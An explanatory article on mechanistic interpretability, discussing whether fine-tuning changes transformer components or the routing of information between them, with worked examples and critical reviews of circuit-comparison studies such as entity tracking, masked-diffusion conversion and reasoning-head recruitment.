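# Different components or different routing: how to explain why similar transformer models behave differently

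## What counts as a different component and what counts as different routing

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, and developers train them in stages. They first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on narrower material. This produces a second model with the same architecture and somewhat different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Despite their similarity, the two models may answer the same prompt quite differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to explain why. Most of their evidence on pairs of models comes from small and medium-sized models whose weights are public.

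In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) studied pairs of base and fine-tuned models, including one in which only the fine-tuned model replies in German. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token in the KV cache, which later tokens draw on. Loos and Eberle copied the cache from the fine-tuned model into the unmodified base model, which was enough to make it reply in German. Copying in the opposite direction weakened or removed fine-tuned behaviours. Since the base model's weights were unchanged, it must already have contained parts able to produce a German answer once the right information reached them. The experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning did to the parts that fill the cache.

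When two similar models behave differently, there are three possible explanations. One model may rely on a part that does nothing useful in the other. Both may rely on the part, but training has changed what it computes. Or the part may compute the same thing in both models but receive different information or have more or less influence on later computation.

Studying each model on its own will not show whether they differ in components or in routing. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call this problem explanatory underdetermination. An analysis of an updated model can list the features behind its answers, but it cannot show whether the update introduced them. They give the invented example of a medical assistant that recommends immediate help in 90% of urgent cases and, after a further change, in 20%. Inspecting the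 later version might show that it relies heavily on words such as "mild" and "wait", but only a matched comparison with the earlier version can show whether that reliance is new.

### The parts of a transformer

At every token position a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token, and every component adds its output to it. After L layers the stream at a position is a plain sum:

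h(L) = h(0) + [attention + MLP output of layer 1] + … + [attention + MLP output of layer L]

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Each component reads from the stream by applying a matrix to it and writes by adding to it, though normalisation steps complicate this slightly by rescaling the stream before each reading. Multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix gives what the paper calls virtual weights, which describe how much of the earlier component's output the later one reads.

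The residual stream's coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Whether two models trained from scratch have "the same component" is therefore open to argument. A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the third head of layer nine in one has an obvious counterpart in the other, and comparisons of base and fine-tuned models rely on this correspondence.

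The layers contain two kinds of component. One is the MLP block, which works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives its output as W2 σ(W1h + b1) + b2. The block multiplies the stream h by a matrix W1, passes each resulting number (each neuron) through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix W2.

An attention head moves information between positions. It turns the stream at the current position into a query vector and the stream at each position it can read into a key vector, and it scores each position by the dot product of query and key. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. Separately, the head turns the stream at each position into a value vector, adds the value vectors up in the proportions that the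 pattern gives, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If A(i,j) is the attention from position i to position j, the head writes at position i

W_O × [sum over j of A(i,j) × W_V x(j)]

The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect a head's output only through the attention pattern A, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine only what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat which positions a head reads from as completely separable from what it reads and writes. They propose a thought experiment in which we run the model once, record all the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model built from attention heads alone, the logits (the scores used to choose the next token) are then a linear function of the input tokens.

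Separable parts can still influence each other across layers. A head in a later layer computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that earlier heads have altered. Altered queries or keys change which positions the later head attends to, while altered values change the information it moves from those positions. Both effects can occur without any change to the later head's weights.

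### Nodes, edges and interventions

Researchers represent a model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections by which one component's output affects another. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that is enough to reproduce a behaviour, as judged by some stated test.

Researchers test whether a node matters by replacing its output and measuring the effect. In ablation, the replacement is zero, the node's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Barez and colleagues write the effect as M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement), where M is a score computed from the model's output, often the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer.

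Activation patching follows the same formula, but the replacement is chosen for the information it carries. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and one position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, the inserted activation was enough to carry over the Eiffel Tower's answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this procedure from a cross-model version, in which the prompt stays fixed and the activation comes from a different model. Path patching replaces what travels along a single edge, and gradient-based attribution estimates such effects when there are too many edges to test one by one. Weight grafting copies parameters instead of activations.

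A patch can change a model's output without transferring any information. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once, but early in training the open model Pythia 160M tends to give John the higher logit. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at John's second mention with the one from a sentence that had Alice in that position. This shifted the gap between the two names' logits by 0.953 in Mary's favour, while random noise of the same magnitude shifted it by 0.920. Nearly all of the patch's effect therefore came from destroying the original activation.

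### Three ways for two models to differ

Routing means which information reaches which component, and how strongly. It is implicit in an ordinary transformer because no dedicated part controls it. Attention patterns route information between positions, and the fit between one component's output matrix and a later component's input matrix routes it between layers. Training shapes both the attention patterns and the fit between matrices.

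That definition makes the three explanations more exact. A component belongs to only one model's mechanism if ablating it harms the behaviour in that model but ablating its counterpart in the other model does not. A shared component computes a different function in each model if the same input produces different outputs. If it computes the same function in both, the models may still differ in the input it receives or in the weight that later components give its output.

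A change to a head's query and key weights can count as both a changed function and changed routing. Suppose fine-tuning alters only W_Q and W_K in one head. Someone comparing parameters will correctly report a change inside the component, since the head now writes something different when it receives the same stream. Someone tracing information will also be correct to report a change of routing, since the head now carries the same kind of content from different positions. It helps to treat the query-key and value-output parts as separate units and say whether the weights or the inputs of each changed.

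Shifts in attention are easy to measure. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares every head of a model before and after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices. Throughout layers 8 to 22, the fine-tuned model attended more between the query and the document, while attention to matching words mostly fell from layer 11 onwards. These measurements show that heads read from different places, but not whether the heads' own query-key weights changed or the residual stream they read from did.

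A large shift in a head also does not have to be causally important. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures each head's shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and uses a separate method to identify the causally important components.

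Dahiya and Blondin's early and late checkpoints of Pythia 160M show that real cases can be hard to classify. At step 2,000 of training, the model prefers the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts. By the end it is nearly always right, and one particular head helps by lowering the score of the repeated name. At the early checkpoint, that head gives less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention and does almost nothing to lower the name's score. An ablation study would identify the head as a component used only in the mature model, while an attention map would show a head that reads from the wrong place. Dahiya and Blondin also copied the mature parameters of the corresponding head into early checkpoints of three Pythia models, which recovered between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. The head's own weights therefore account for much of the improvement,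 but the transplant does not show how much is due to its query-key matrices and how much to its value-output matrices. The remaining improvement has to come from changes elsewhere in the model.

### Explicit routers and modularity

Some transformers have a part that only does routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router network that picks a few for each token. The attention-based router in *Optimizing MoE Routers* (2025), for instance, turns the token's vector into a query, compares it with one learned vector per expert, and by default uses the eight best matches. Researchers can log which experts the router picked, whereas in an ordinary transformer they have to infer the routing from attention patterns and interventions.

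In a model with an explicit router, the router does only part of the routing, because attention heads also move information between positions. Changing the router can change the attention weights too. *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026) reports that when only the routing parameters of a mixture-of-experts model were trained, the attention weights in the following layers changed and wrong answers became shorter.

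Modularity is a different idea. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for functional specialisation, where each module has its own purpose and the system reuses it consistently for that purpose. The paper separates the routing function, which controls the flow of information to the modules, from the computation inside them. Routing can be fixed or learned. It can also be hard, with some modules switched off, or soft, with all of them contributing in different proportions. An attention pattern resembles soft routing, except that it weights positions instead of modules.

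A transformer is built with separate heads, but that does not make it modular in this sense. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether ordinary networks are modular. Several groups found clusters of neurons that specialise, but a 2021 experiment found that a network tends not to reuse the same sub-network for similar sub-tasks. Two models may therefore share a head that matters for a behaviour in both, even if that head has no single function.

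### A head with two attention patterns

Take one attention head, present in model A and model B, that reads from two earlier positions. In both models the value at one position is +1 and at the other −1. The head's attention pattern is (0.8, 0.2) in model A and (0.3, 0.7) in model B, so it writes

Model A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Model B: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

Setting the head's output to zero removes 0.6 from model A and −0.4 from model B. Both effects are sizeable, so the head is listed as an important component in both models, and the two lists agree. The change of sign is a clue, but ranking heads by the magnitude of their effects would hide it. If we exchange the attention patterns but keep each model's own values, the head writes −0.4 in model A and 0.6 in model B, so the entire difference was in the routing.

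Suppose another model, C, has the same attention pattern as model A but has the values −1 and +2. Its head writes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, the same as in model B, so ablating the head cannot distinguish B from C. Copying the head's whole output into model A would not distinguish them either, because the copied output is −0.4 in both cases. Exchanging attention patterns would. Putting A's pattern into C changes nothing, while putting A's values into C restores the output to 0.6.

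The attention pattern alone is also not enough. The KL divergence of A's pattern from B's is about 0.53 whatever the values are. If both positions held the value +1, the head would write 1 in both models despite the shift in attention.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, carried out this kind of exchange on looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Both runs in each comparison used identical weights, so changed parameters cannot explain any difference between them. The task was to follow links in a graph. In the first run, the model looks up node C, which leads to D. In the second, it looks up A, which leads to B. In that graph, C leads to E. Copying only the attention pattern from the first run into the second should make the model look up C there and answer E, whereas copying the attention head's full output should carry over the first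 run's answer, D.

In the small graph models, pattern copying produced E in 77.8% of cases, and output copying produced D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model given a similar task in words, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a linear map that alters the stream before a loop to select the next step. They then copied only the resulting attention patterns into runs without the map. In the graph models, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, far below the 99.7% achieved with the map. In Ouro, copying the patterns alone gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 with the map, and copying the values alone gave none. The change in routing therefore reproduced part of the map's effect in the graph models and nearly all of it in Ouro. The same components performed different computations because they received different information.

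Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so even if exchanging attention patterns between the base and fine-tuned models succeeds, we still don't know why the patterns differ. W_Q and W_K may have changed, or earlier components may now write something different into the residual stream.

### Why the shares depend on the order

When a component's function and its input have both changed, it is natural to ask how much of the difference each accounts for. Let the component compute fA on the input xA in model A, and fB on the input xB in model B. Then

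fB(xB) − fA(xA) = [fB(xB) − fA(xB)] + [fA(xB) − fA(xA)]

The bracket with two functions and one input is the part of the difference due to the function, and the bracket with one function and two inputs is the part due to the input. For example, if fA(x) = 2x and fB(x) = 3x, with xA = 1 and xB = 4, the outputs are 2 and 12, a difference of 10. Since fA(xB) = 8, the function accounts for 12 − 8 = 4 and the input for 8 − 2 = 6.

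We can also split the difference using the other intermediate value, fB(xA) = 3. The function then accounts for 3 − 2 = 1 and the input for 12 − 3 = 9. Both calculations are exact, and they describe the same two models.

The discrepancy comes from an interaction between the two changes. Changing only the function adds 1 and changing only the input adds 6, but changing both adds 10. The remaining (3 − 2) × (4 − 1) = 3 appears only when both change. It counts toward the function if we change the input first, and toward the input if we change the function first. Averaging the two orders gives 2.5 for the function and 7.5 for the input, but this is a convention for dividing the 3 and adds no information about the models. If fB had been 2x + 5, there would have been no interaction, and both orders would have given the same shares.

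*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved the corresponding result for activation patching between two prompts in one model. Inserting a component's clean activation into the corrupted run measures the component's effect without the interaction, while inserting its corrupted activation into the clean run measures the effect plus the interaction.

In GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, one head that copies the correct name to the output has an effect of 2.575 by one method and 0.294 by the other, with an interaction of −2.281. The head ranks first or twelfth among the model's 144 heads, depending on the direction of the patch.

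The interaction is smaller when the two runs are more similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of a model's heads in the two directions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996). With more heavily altered Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. By the same reasoning, a lightly fine-tuned model should be easier to compare with its base than a heavily retrained one, although these experiments compared prompts, not models. In either case, a single percentage for "routing" means little unless researchers report both orders or state the interaction separately.

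### Three views of what training does

One view is that training mostly redirects existing parts. A 2024 activation-patching experiment, which *Representational Inertia* (2026) cites as a precursor, found that fine-tuning enhanced a model's existing mechanism for tracking entities rather than replacing it. Loos and Eberle's transfer of German replies into an unmodified base model also fits this view.

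The opposing view is that training builds new components. The architecture fixes the number of heads and MLP blocks, so a "new" component has to be an existing head or block that previously did little and now has a new function. Dahiya and Blondin's name-suppressing head is a good example, though it arose during pretraining, when a model has much more left to learn than during typical fine-tuning.

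A more sceptical position is that the question has no answer until someone chooses a unit of analysis. Barez and colleagues note that circuits for the same behaviour may consist of whole attention and MLP modules, learned features, or single neurons, which makes the results hard to compare. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes another unit. It splits a weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction in the input and write one direction in the output, and that matter only for some tokens. Fine-tuning that adds one such piece to an existing head adds a new component if we count pieces, but not if we count heads.

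The sceptics are right that the unit has to be chosen first, but once it is, the other two views make different predictions. The table uses heads and MLP blocks as units. Circuit overlap is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The table omits copying all of a head's weights because they include the query-key matrices, so a successful transplant is compatible with both views.

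| Test | Training mostly redirects existing parts | Training builds new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The same components matter in both models, though the effects may differ in size or sign | Some components matter in the fine-tuned model while their counterparts in the base model do almost nothing |
| Circuit overlap | High for nodes, with the differences mainly in the edges | Lower for nodes, because the fine-tuned model's circuit contains nodes that the base model's circuit lacks |
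| Exchange | Attention patterns or upstream inputs from the fine-tuned model carry most of the new behaviour into the base model | Patterns and inputs alone achieve little; the behaviour moves only with the new component's output, or with its value-output or MLP weights |

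## Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

To measure circuit overlap, researchers have to find a circuit in each model with the same method. Most recent comparisons use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced in 2024. EAP-IG estimates how much each connection contributes to the model's answer, and the highest-scoring connections become the circuit.

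### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

The method compares a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but differs in whatever determines the answer. For arithmetic, the pair might be "12 + 7 =" and "12 − 7 =". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and records what each component writes to the residual stream. Component u writes z in the clean run and z′ in the corrupted run. If z and z′ are equal, no edge leaving u can explain why the answers differ, so the first factor in an edge's score is z − z′.

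The second factor is a gradient, the rate at which some measure L of the model's output changes as the input of the receiving component v changes. L may be the gap between two answers' logits, or the KL divergence of the output from the clean output. Multiplying the difference by the gradient estimates how much L depends on whether v receives u's clean or corrupted output. The same gradients can be used for every edge, which avoids the separate run that path patching needs for each. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) scored between 87,000 and 390,000 edges this way in models of three to four billion parameters.

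A gradient taken at a single point can give a misleading estimate of an edge's importance. Suppose an answer's score rises one-for-one with the value on an edge until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. The value is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The gradient at 2 is zero, which suggests that the edge is irrelevant, but replacing 2 with 0 would lower the score by 1. KL divergence from the clean output always has this problem at the clean prompt, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is therefore zero.

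Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging over a path. The experimenter blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean, and computes the gradient at each step. With m = 5, the edge in the example takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true effect of 1. The full score is

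score(u → v) = (z − z′) · (1/m) × [sum over steps k = 1 to m of ∂L/∂(input of v)]

where the dot means a dot product, since outputs and inputs are vectors. The experimenter averages the size of each edge's score over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges, keeps the top ones, and drops any node left without a connection.

The last step is to test the circuit's faithfulness. Researchers run the model with clean values on the circuit's edges and corrupted values on all the others, then compare its performance with that of the intact model. A circuit that passes is sufficient for the behaviour, though other circuits might pass too. Researchers choose how many edges to keep, and in the studies below the number ranges from the top 50 edges to the top 5% of all edges in the model. In one version of its analysis, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) makes this choice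 less arbitrary by keeping the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness above 0.85.

### Shared nodes with different edges

Two circuits can contain the same nodes and still work differently. Suppose heads A, B and C sit in successive layers. In the base model they form a chain with four edges: prompt → A, A → B, B → C and C → output. In the fine-tuned model each head reads the prompt and writes to the output directly, which makes six edges. The node overlap is 3/3, or 1. The circuits share only two of their eight distinct edges, prompt → A and C → output, so the edge overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. Comparing only the lists of heads would show no change, although C no longer depends on A or B.

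Part of any gap between node overlap and edge overlap comes from how they are counted. A node stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head with ten edges can lose nine of them without lowering the node overlap. High node overlap is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for entirely different tasks in Gemma-2 models had component overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00.

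Edges, however, differ even between circuits extracted from the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from the same model using different versions of the same task and found an average edge overlap between 0.30 and 0.66. An edge overlap of 0.5 between a base model and its fine-tuned version is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning rewired anything.

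### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for reuse in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They told models which objects were in seven lettered boxes, then asked for the contents of one with a prompt ending in words such as "Box F contains the". The base model, Llama-7B, answered correctly 66% of the time, where guessing would score 14%. Of its three fine-tuned versions, Vicuna-7B, trained on user conversations, scored 67%. Goat-7B (trained with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (trained without it) were both fine-tuned on arithmetic and scored 82%, although the box task was not part of their fine-tuning.

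Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find the base model's circuit. They began with the heads that most directly affected the answer and worked backward through the heads that fed them, and pruning left a circuit of 72 heads. In each fine-tuned model, they kept these heads and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. The circuit's faithfulness was 1.00 in Llama, 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat, while random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. In Goat, the circuit alone reached 73% accuracy, higher than the whole base model.

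The heads form four groups that work in sequence. Structure readers collect information around the first mention of the box's label. Position detectors use it to find the right object's position in the list, and position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt. Value fetchers then attend to the object at that position and copy it to the output. To test this account, Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from altered prompts. If a head carries position, patching it from a prompt about the third box should make the model name the third object in the original list, and patching the position heads did this. The groups had the same functions in all four models, and the value fetchers performed better after fine-tuning.

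Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find the source of the improvement. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised it considerably.

The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs already include the benefit of any earlier improvement. Their success in the transplant therefore doesn't show that their own weights changed. In the transmitter experiment, which is more informative, Llama's own value fetchers did the remaining computation, and they did it better because they received better information about position. At least part of the improvement therefore came from routing into components that the base model already had.

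Goat's circuit complicates the case for reuse. It has 175 heads, 54 of which occur in the corresponding groups of the base circuit. Those 54 make up 75% of the base circuit, but the overlap between the two circuits is only 54/193, or 0.28. Much of the difference in size comes from the search, which Prakash and colleagues started with 200 heads for Goat and 90 for Llama. Path patching ranks heads but gives no clear cutoff. Prakash and colleagues also used heads from the larger, fine-tuned circuits in their transplants, so the gains could come from improved shared heads, added heads, or both.

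### Tasks that the base model does badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such findings may not apply to practical fine-tuning, where the base model usually performs poorly at first. They chose arithmetic tasks on which Pythia-1.4B did badly. Fine-tuning all its weights raised accuracy from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing number sequences, from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples, and from 18.3% to 79.2% on sums and differences with numbers up to 300. LoRA produced similar gains.

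They ran EAP-IG at successive checkpoints and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. For most tasks, faithfulness stayed above 80% at every checkpoint, including the one before fine-tuning. The lowest figure before fine-tuning was 77.5%. Faithfulness compares a circuit with its own model, so a circuit from an early checkpoint can score well by reproducing that model's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between successive checkpoints, divided each count by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over checkpoints. By this measure, edges changed two to three times as fast as nodes. Edges also changed faster than nodes under full fine-tuning, under two alternatives to LoRA, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Added nodes were mostly in the middle and later layers, while edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers.

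The ratio is hard to interpret. An edge that leaves the circuit and returns counts as two changes, so the rate does not measure how much the first and last circuits have in common. Edges would also change faster than nodes in almost any comparison, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. The ratio for two circuits extracted from the same unchanged model is needed for comparison, but it is missing.

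Using the edge changes to guide training gives better evidence that they matter. Wang and colleagues gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers with the most edge changes. This scored 92.2% on number sequences, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the larger matrices. On sums up to 300, the scores were 82.7% and 77.5%, but on multiplication and division they differed by only half a point. The edge changes therefore identify layers where extra training capacity helps. They don't show whether the heads at either end of an edge changed what they compute or only what they read.

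The results for entity tracking and arithmetic conflict less than they seem to, because both studies found that most of the original nodes survived fine-tuning, and Prakash and colleagues did not measure edge overlap. Pandere and colleagues measured nodes and edges in the same models, using prompts that state a falsehood, for instance that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B accepted short false statements 65% to 87% of the time, and the instruction-tuned versions 22% to 37%. Despite this change in behavior, node overlap between the two versions was 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma. Edge overlap was lower, at 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54.

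Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count overlaps above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low, and they concluded that tuning had reweighted the same heads instead of bringing new ones into the circuit. Qwen's node overlap only just reaches the 0.6 threshold. The edge figures cover only the top 50 edges, and the rankings of all edges correlated at 0.69 to 0.72, so some of the apparent rewiring may come from edges that crossed the top-50 cut-off after a small change in rank.

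*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied how a number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. For both a Qwen and a Llama model, the base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of their top 5% of edges, an intersection over union of just under 0.5. Within a single model, the circuits for a low number and a high number shared 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the top edges only slightly more than changing the number in the prompt did.

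### Converting a model to masked diffusion

Unlike instruction tuning, the post-training studied in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) changes how a model generates text. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right, and each position can use only earlier ones. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using context from both directions. Developers can make one by further training an autoregressive model, as they did to create Dream-7B from Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B from LLaMA-2-7B.

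Kong and colleagues kept the top 1,000 edges for each of four tasks. Two of the tasks, the Mary-and-John sentences and naming a year later than a given one, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two require the model to use the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling it supplies a phrase missing from the middle of a sentence. The table gives the edge overlap for each pair of models and the circuit's average layer, weighted by attribution score, before and after conversion.

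| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen to Dream | Average layer | Edge overlap, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The clearest result is that circuits in both pairs of models move to early layers on the two tasks that need the whole sequence. The overlap in edges separates the tasks less well. The Qwen pair shares more edges on infilling than on the Mary-and-John sentences, even though Kong and colleagues class infilling as the more reorganised task.

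Both nodes and edges changed here. On Countdown, the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring components was also below 0.1 in both pairs. On the Mary-and-John sentences, it was 0.105 in the Qwen pair, lower than the edge overlap.

Two circuits with little overlap can still share the edges that matter most. When Kong and colleagues ablated the edges that the Qwen and Dream circuits share on the Mary-and-John sentences, accuracy fell to 28.1%. Ablating the same number of unshared edges left accuracy at 92.4%. The overlap figure is less dependable, since it doubled from 0.193 to 0.390 when they used a different corrupted prompt that swapped the roles of the two names.

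The study also compares circuits across the steps a diffusion model takes to fill in the blanks, all of which use the same weights. More than 70% of the selected components stayed the same across those steps, and the variation was mainly in the edges. The model's information routes can therefore change during one answer.

The conversion changed the training objective, the direction of attention and the training data at once, so the experiment can't show which change moved the circuits. It also covers only examples that both models got right, about 20% of the Countdown problems.

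### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method may also affect how much of a circuit survives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Several studies have found that models lose less of their existing abilities after RL than after SFT. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) looked for an explanation by comparing the circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions.

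They found circuits with learned masks instead of EAP-IG. Each attention head h gets a number m between 0 and 1, which mixes its output on the original prompt with its output on an altered one:

mixed output = (1 − m) × original output + m × altered output

Optimisation then adjusts the masks to make the model give the altered prompt's answer while replacing as few heads as possible. The selected heads form the circuit.

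The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After SFT, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After RL, it had about 296 and included 68% of the original ones. The gap was similar in the runs that scored high on the science questions, where after two passes through the data the circuit included 59.0% of the original heads with SFT and 72.5% with RL.

These circuits contain about half of the model's heads, so they would overlap considerably by chance. If SFT had replaced the circuit with 265 heads picked at random, the new circuit would still have included 46% of the original heads on average. The observed 52% is only slightly higher. For RL, the chance level is 51%, so the observed 68% is clearer evidence that the original circuit survived.

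Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied RL to the model that had already gone through SFT, so the experiment does not compare RL and SFT from the same starting point. The RL model has more of the original circuit than the SFT model does, so either RL restored heads that SFT had displaced, or the mask search varies from run to run. Extracting a circuit twice from the same model would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

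The link to forgetting is indirect too, because the masks came from chemistry questions, not from tests of the general abilities the models might lose. The RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model did, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. This counts against the common explanation that RL forgets less because it keeps the model's outputs close to the original.

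### Newly recruited heads in reasoning models

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) makes the strongest case in this literature for new components. It studies reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. The main base model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One of its descendants, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was made by distillation, which is SFT on answers written by a stronger model. Park and colleagues trained other descendants themselves, using SFT and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that rewards an answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same problem.

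One study extracted circuits with EAP-IG, using problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and called a head emergent if it was in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not the base model's. The base circuit had 56 heads. Distillation added 32 heads, SFT added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20, depending on the training data. About two thirds of the base circuit's heads and all of its MLP blocks stayed in the distilled model's circuit.

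Under SFT, about half of the new heads had entered the circuit by step 100, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that SFT and distillation build up new reasoning heads, while RL searches for better uses of what the model already has.

RL may not always produce fewer new heads than SFT. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO recruited many more heads later in training, and the pattern looked more like SFT. In the main Qwen experiments, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 40 times higher for SFT than for GRPO on the same data. Larger updates could produce more new heads regardless of the training objective.

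To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of five to ten of them to zero. They did the same with heads found only in the base circuit, then repeated both ablations in the base models. The table gives scores on AIME 2024 and on easier problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

| Model | Test | Intact | New heads removed | Base-only heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
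| Distilled 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Distilled 1.5B | AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 53.0 |
| Distilled 7B | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Distilled 7B | AMC | 81.9 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| Base 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Base 1.5B | AMC | 38.5 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| Base 7B | AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| Base 7B | AMC | 32.5 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

The evidence for the claim is weak. Removing the new heads from the distilled 1.5B model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6, which is about one problem out of 30. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 26.6 to 16.6, or about three problems. But on AMC, removing the base-only heads lowered its score nearly twice as much as removing the new ones. In the distilled 7B model, removing the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3, or four more problems. Park and colleagues suggest that some of the heads that emerge in training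 are unimportant for reasoning or even interfere with it.

Removing the heads from the base 1.5B model cut its AIME 2024 score by about a third, a larger proportion than in the distilled model. This is a further difficulty for the claim that the heads are new, because if they were, removing them from the base model should do almost nothing.

Removing the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) heads reduced scores to almost zero, from 13.3 on AIME 2024, 38.5 on AMC and 56.0 on MATH. Park and colleagues say SFT had recruited these heads. However, their table labels the ablated model as the base model, and the scores before ablation are the base model's. If the label is correct, the base model already depended on those heads before SFT.

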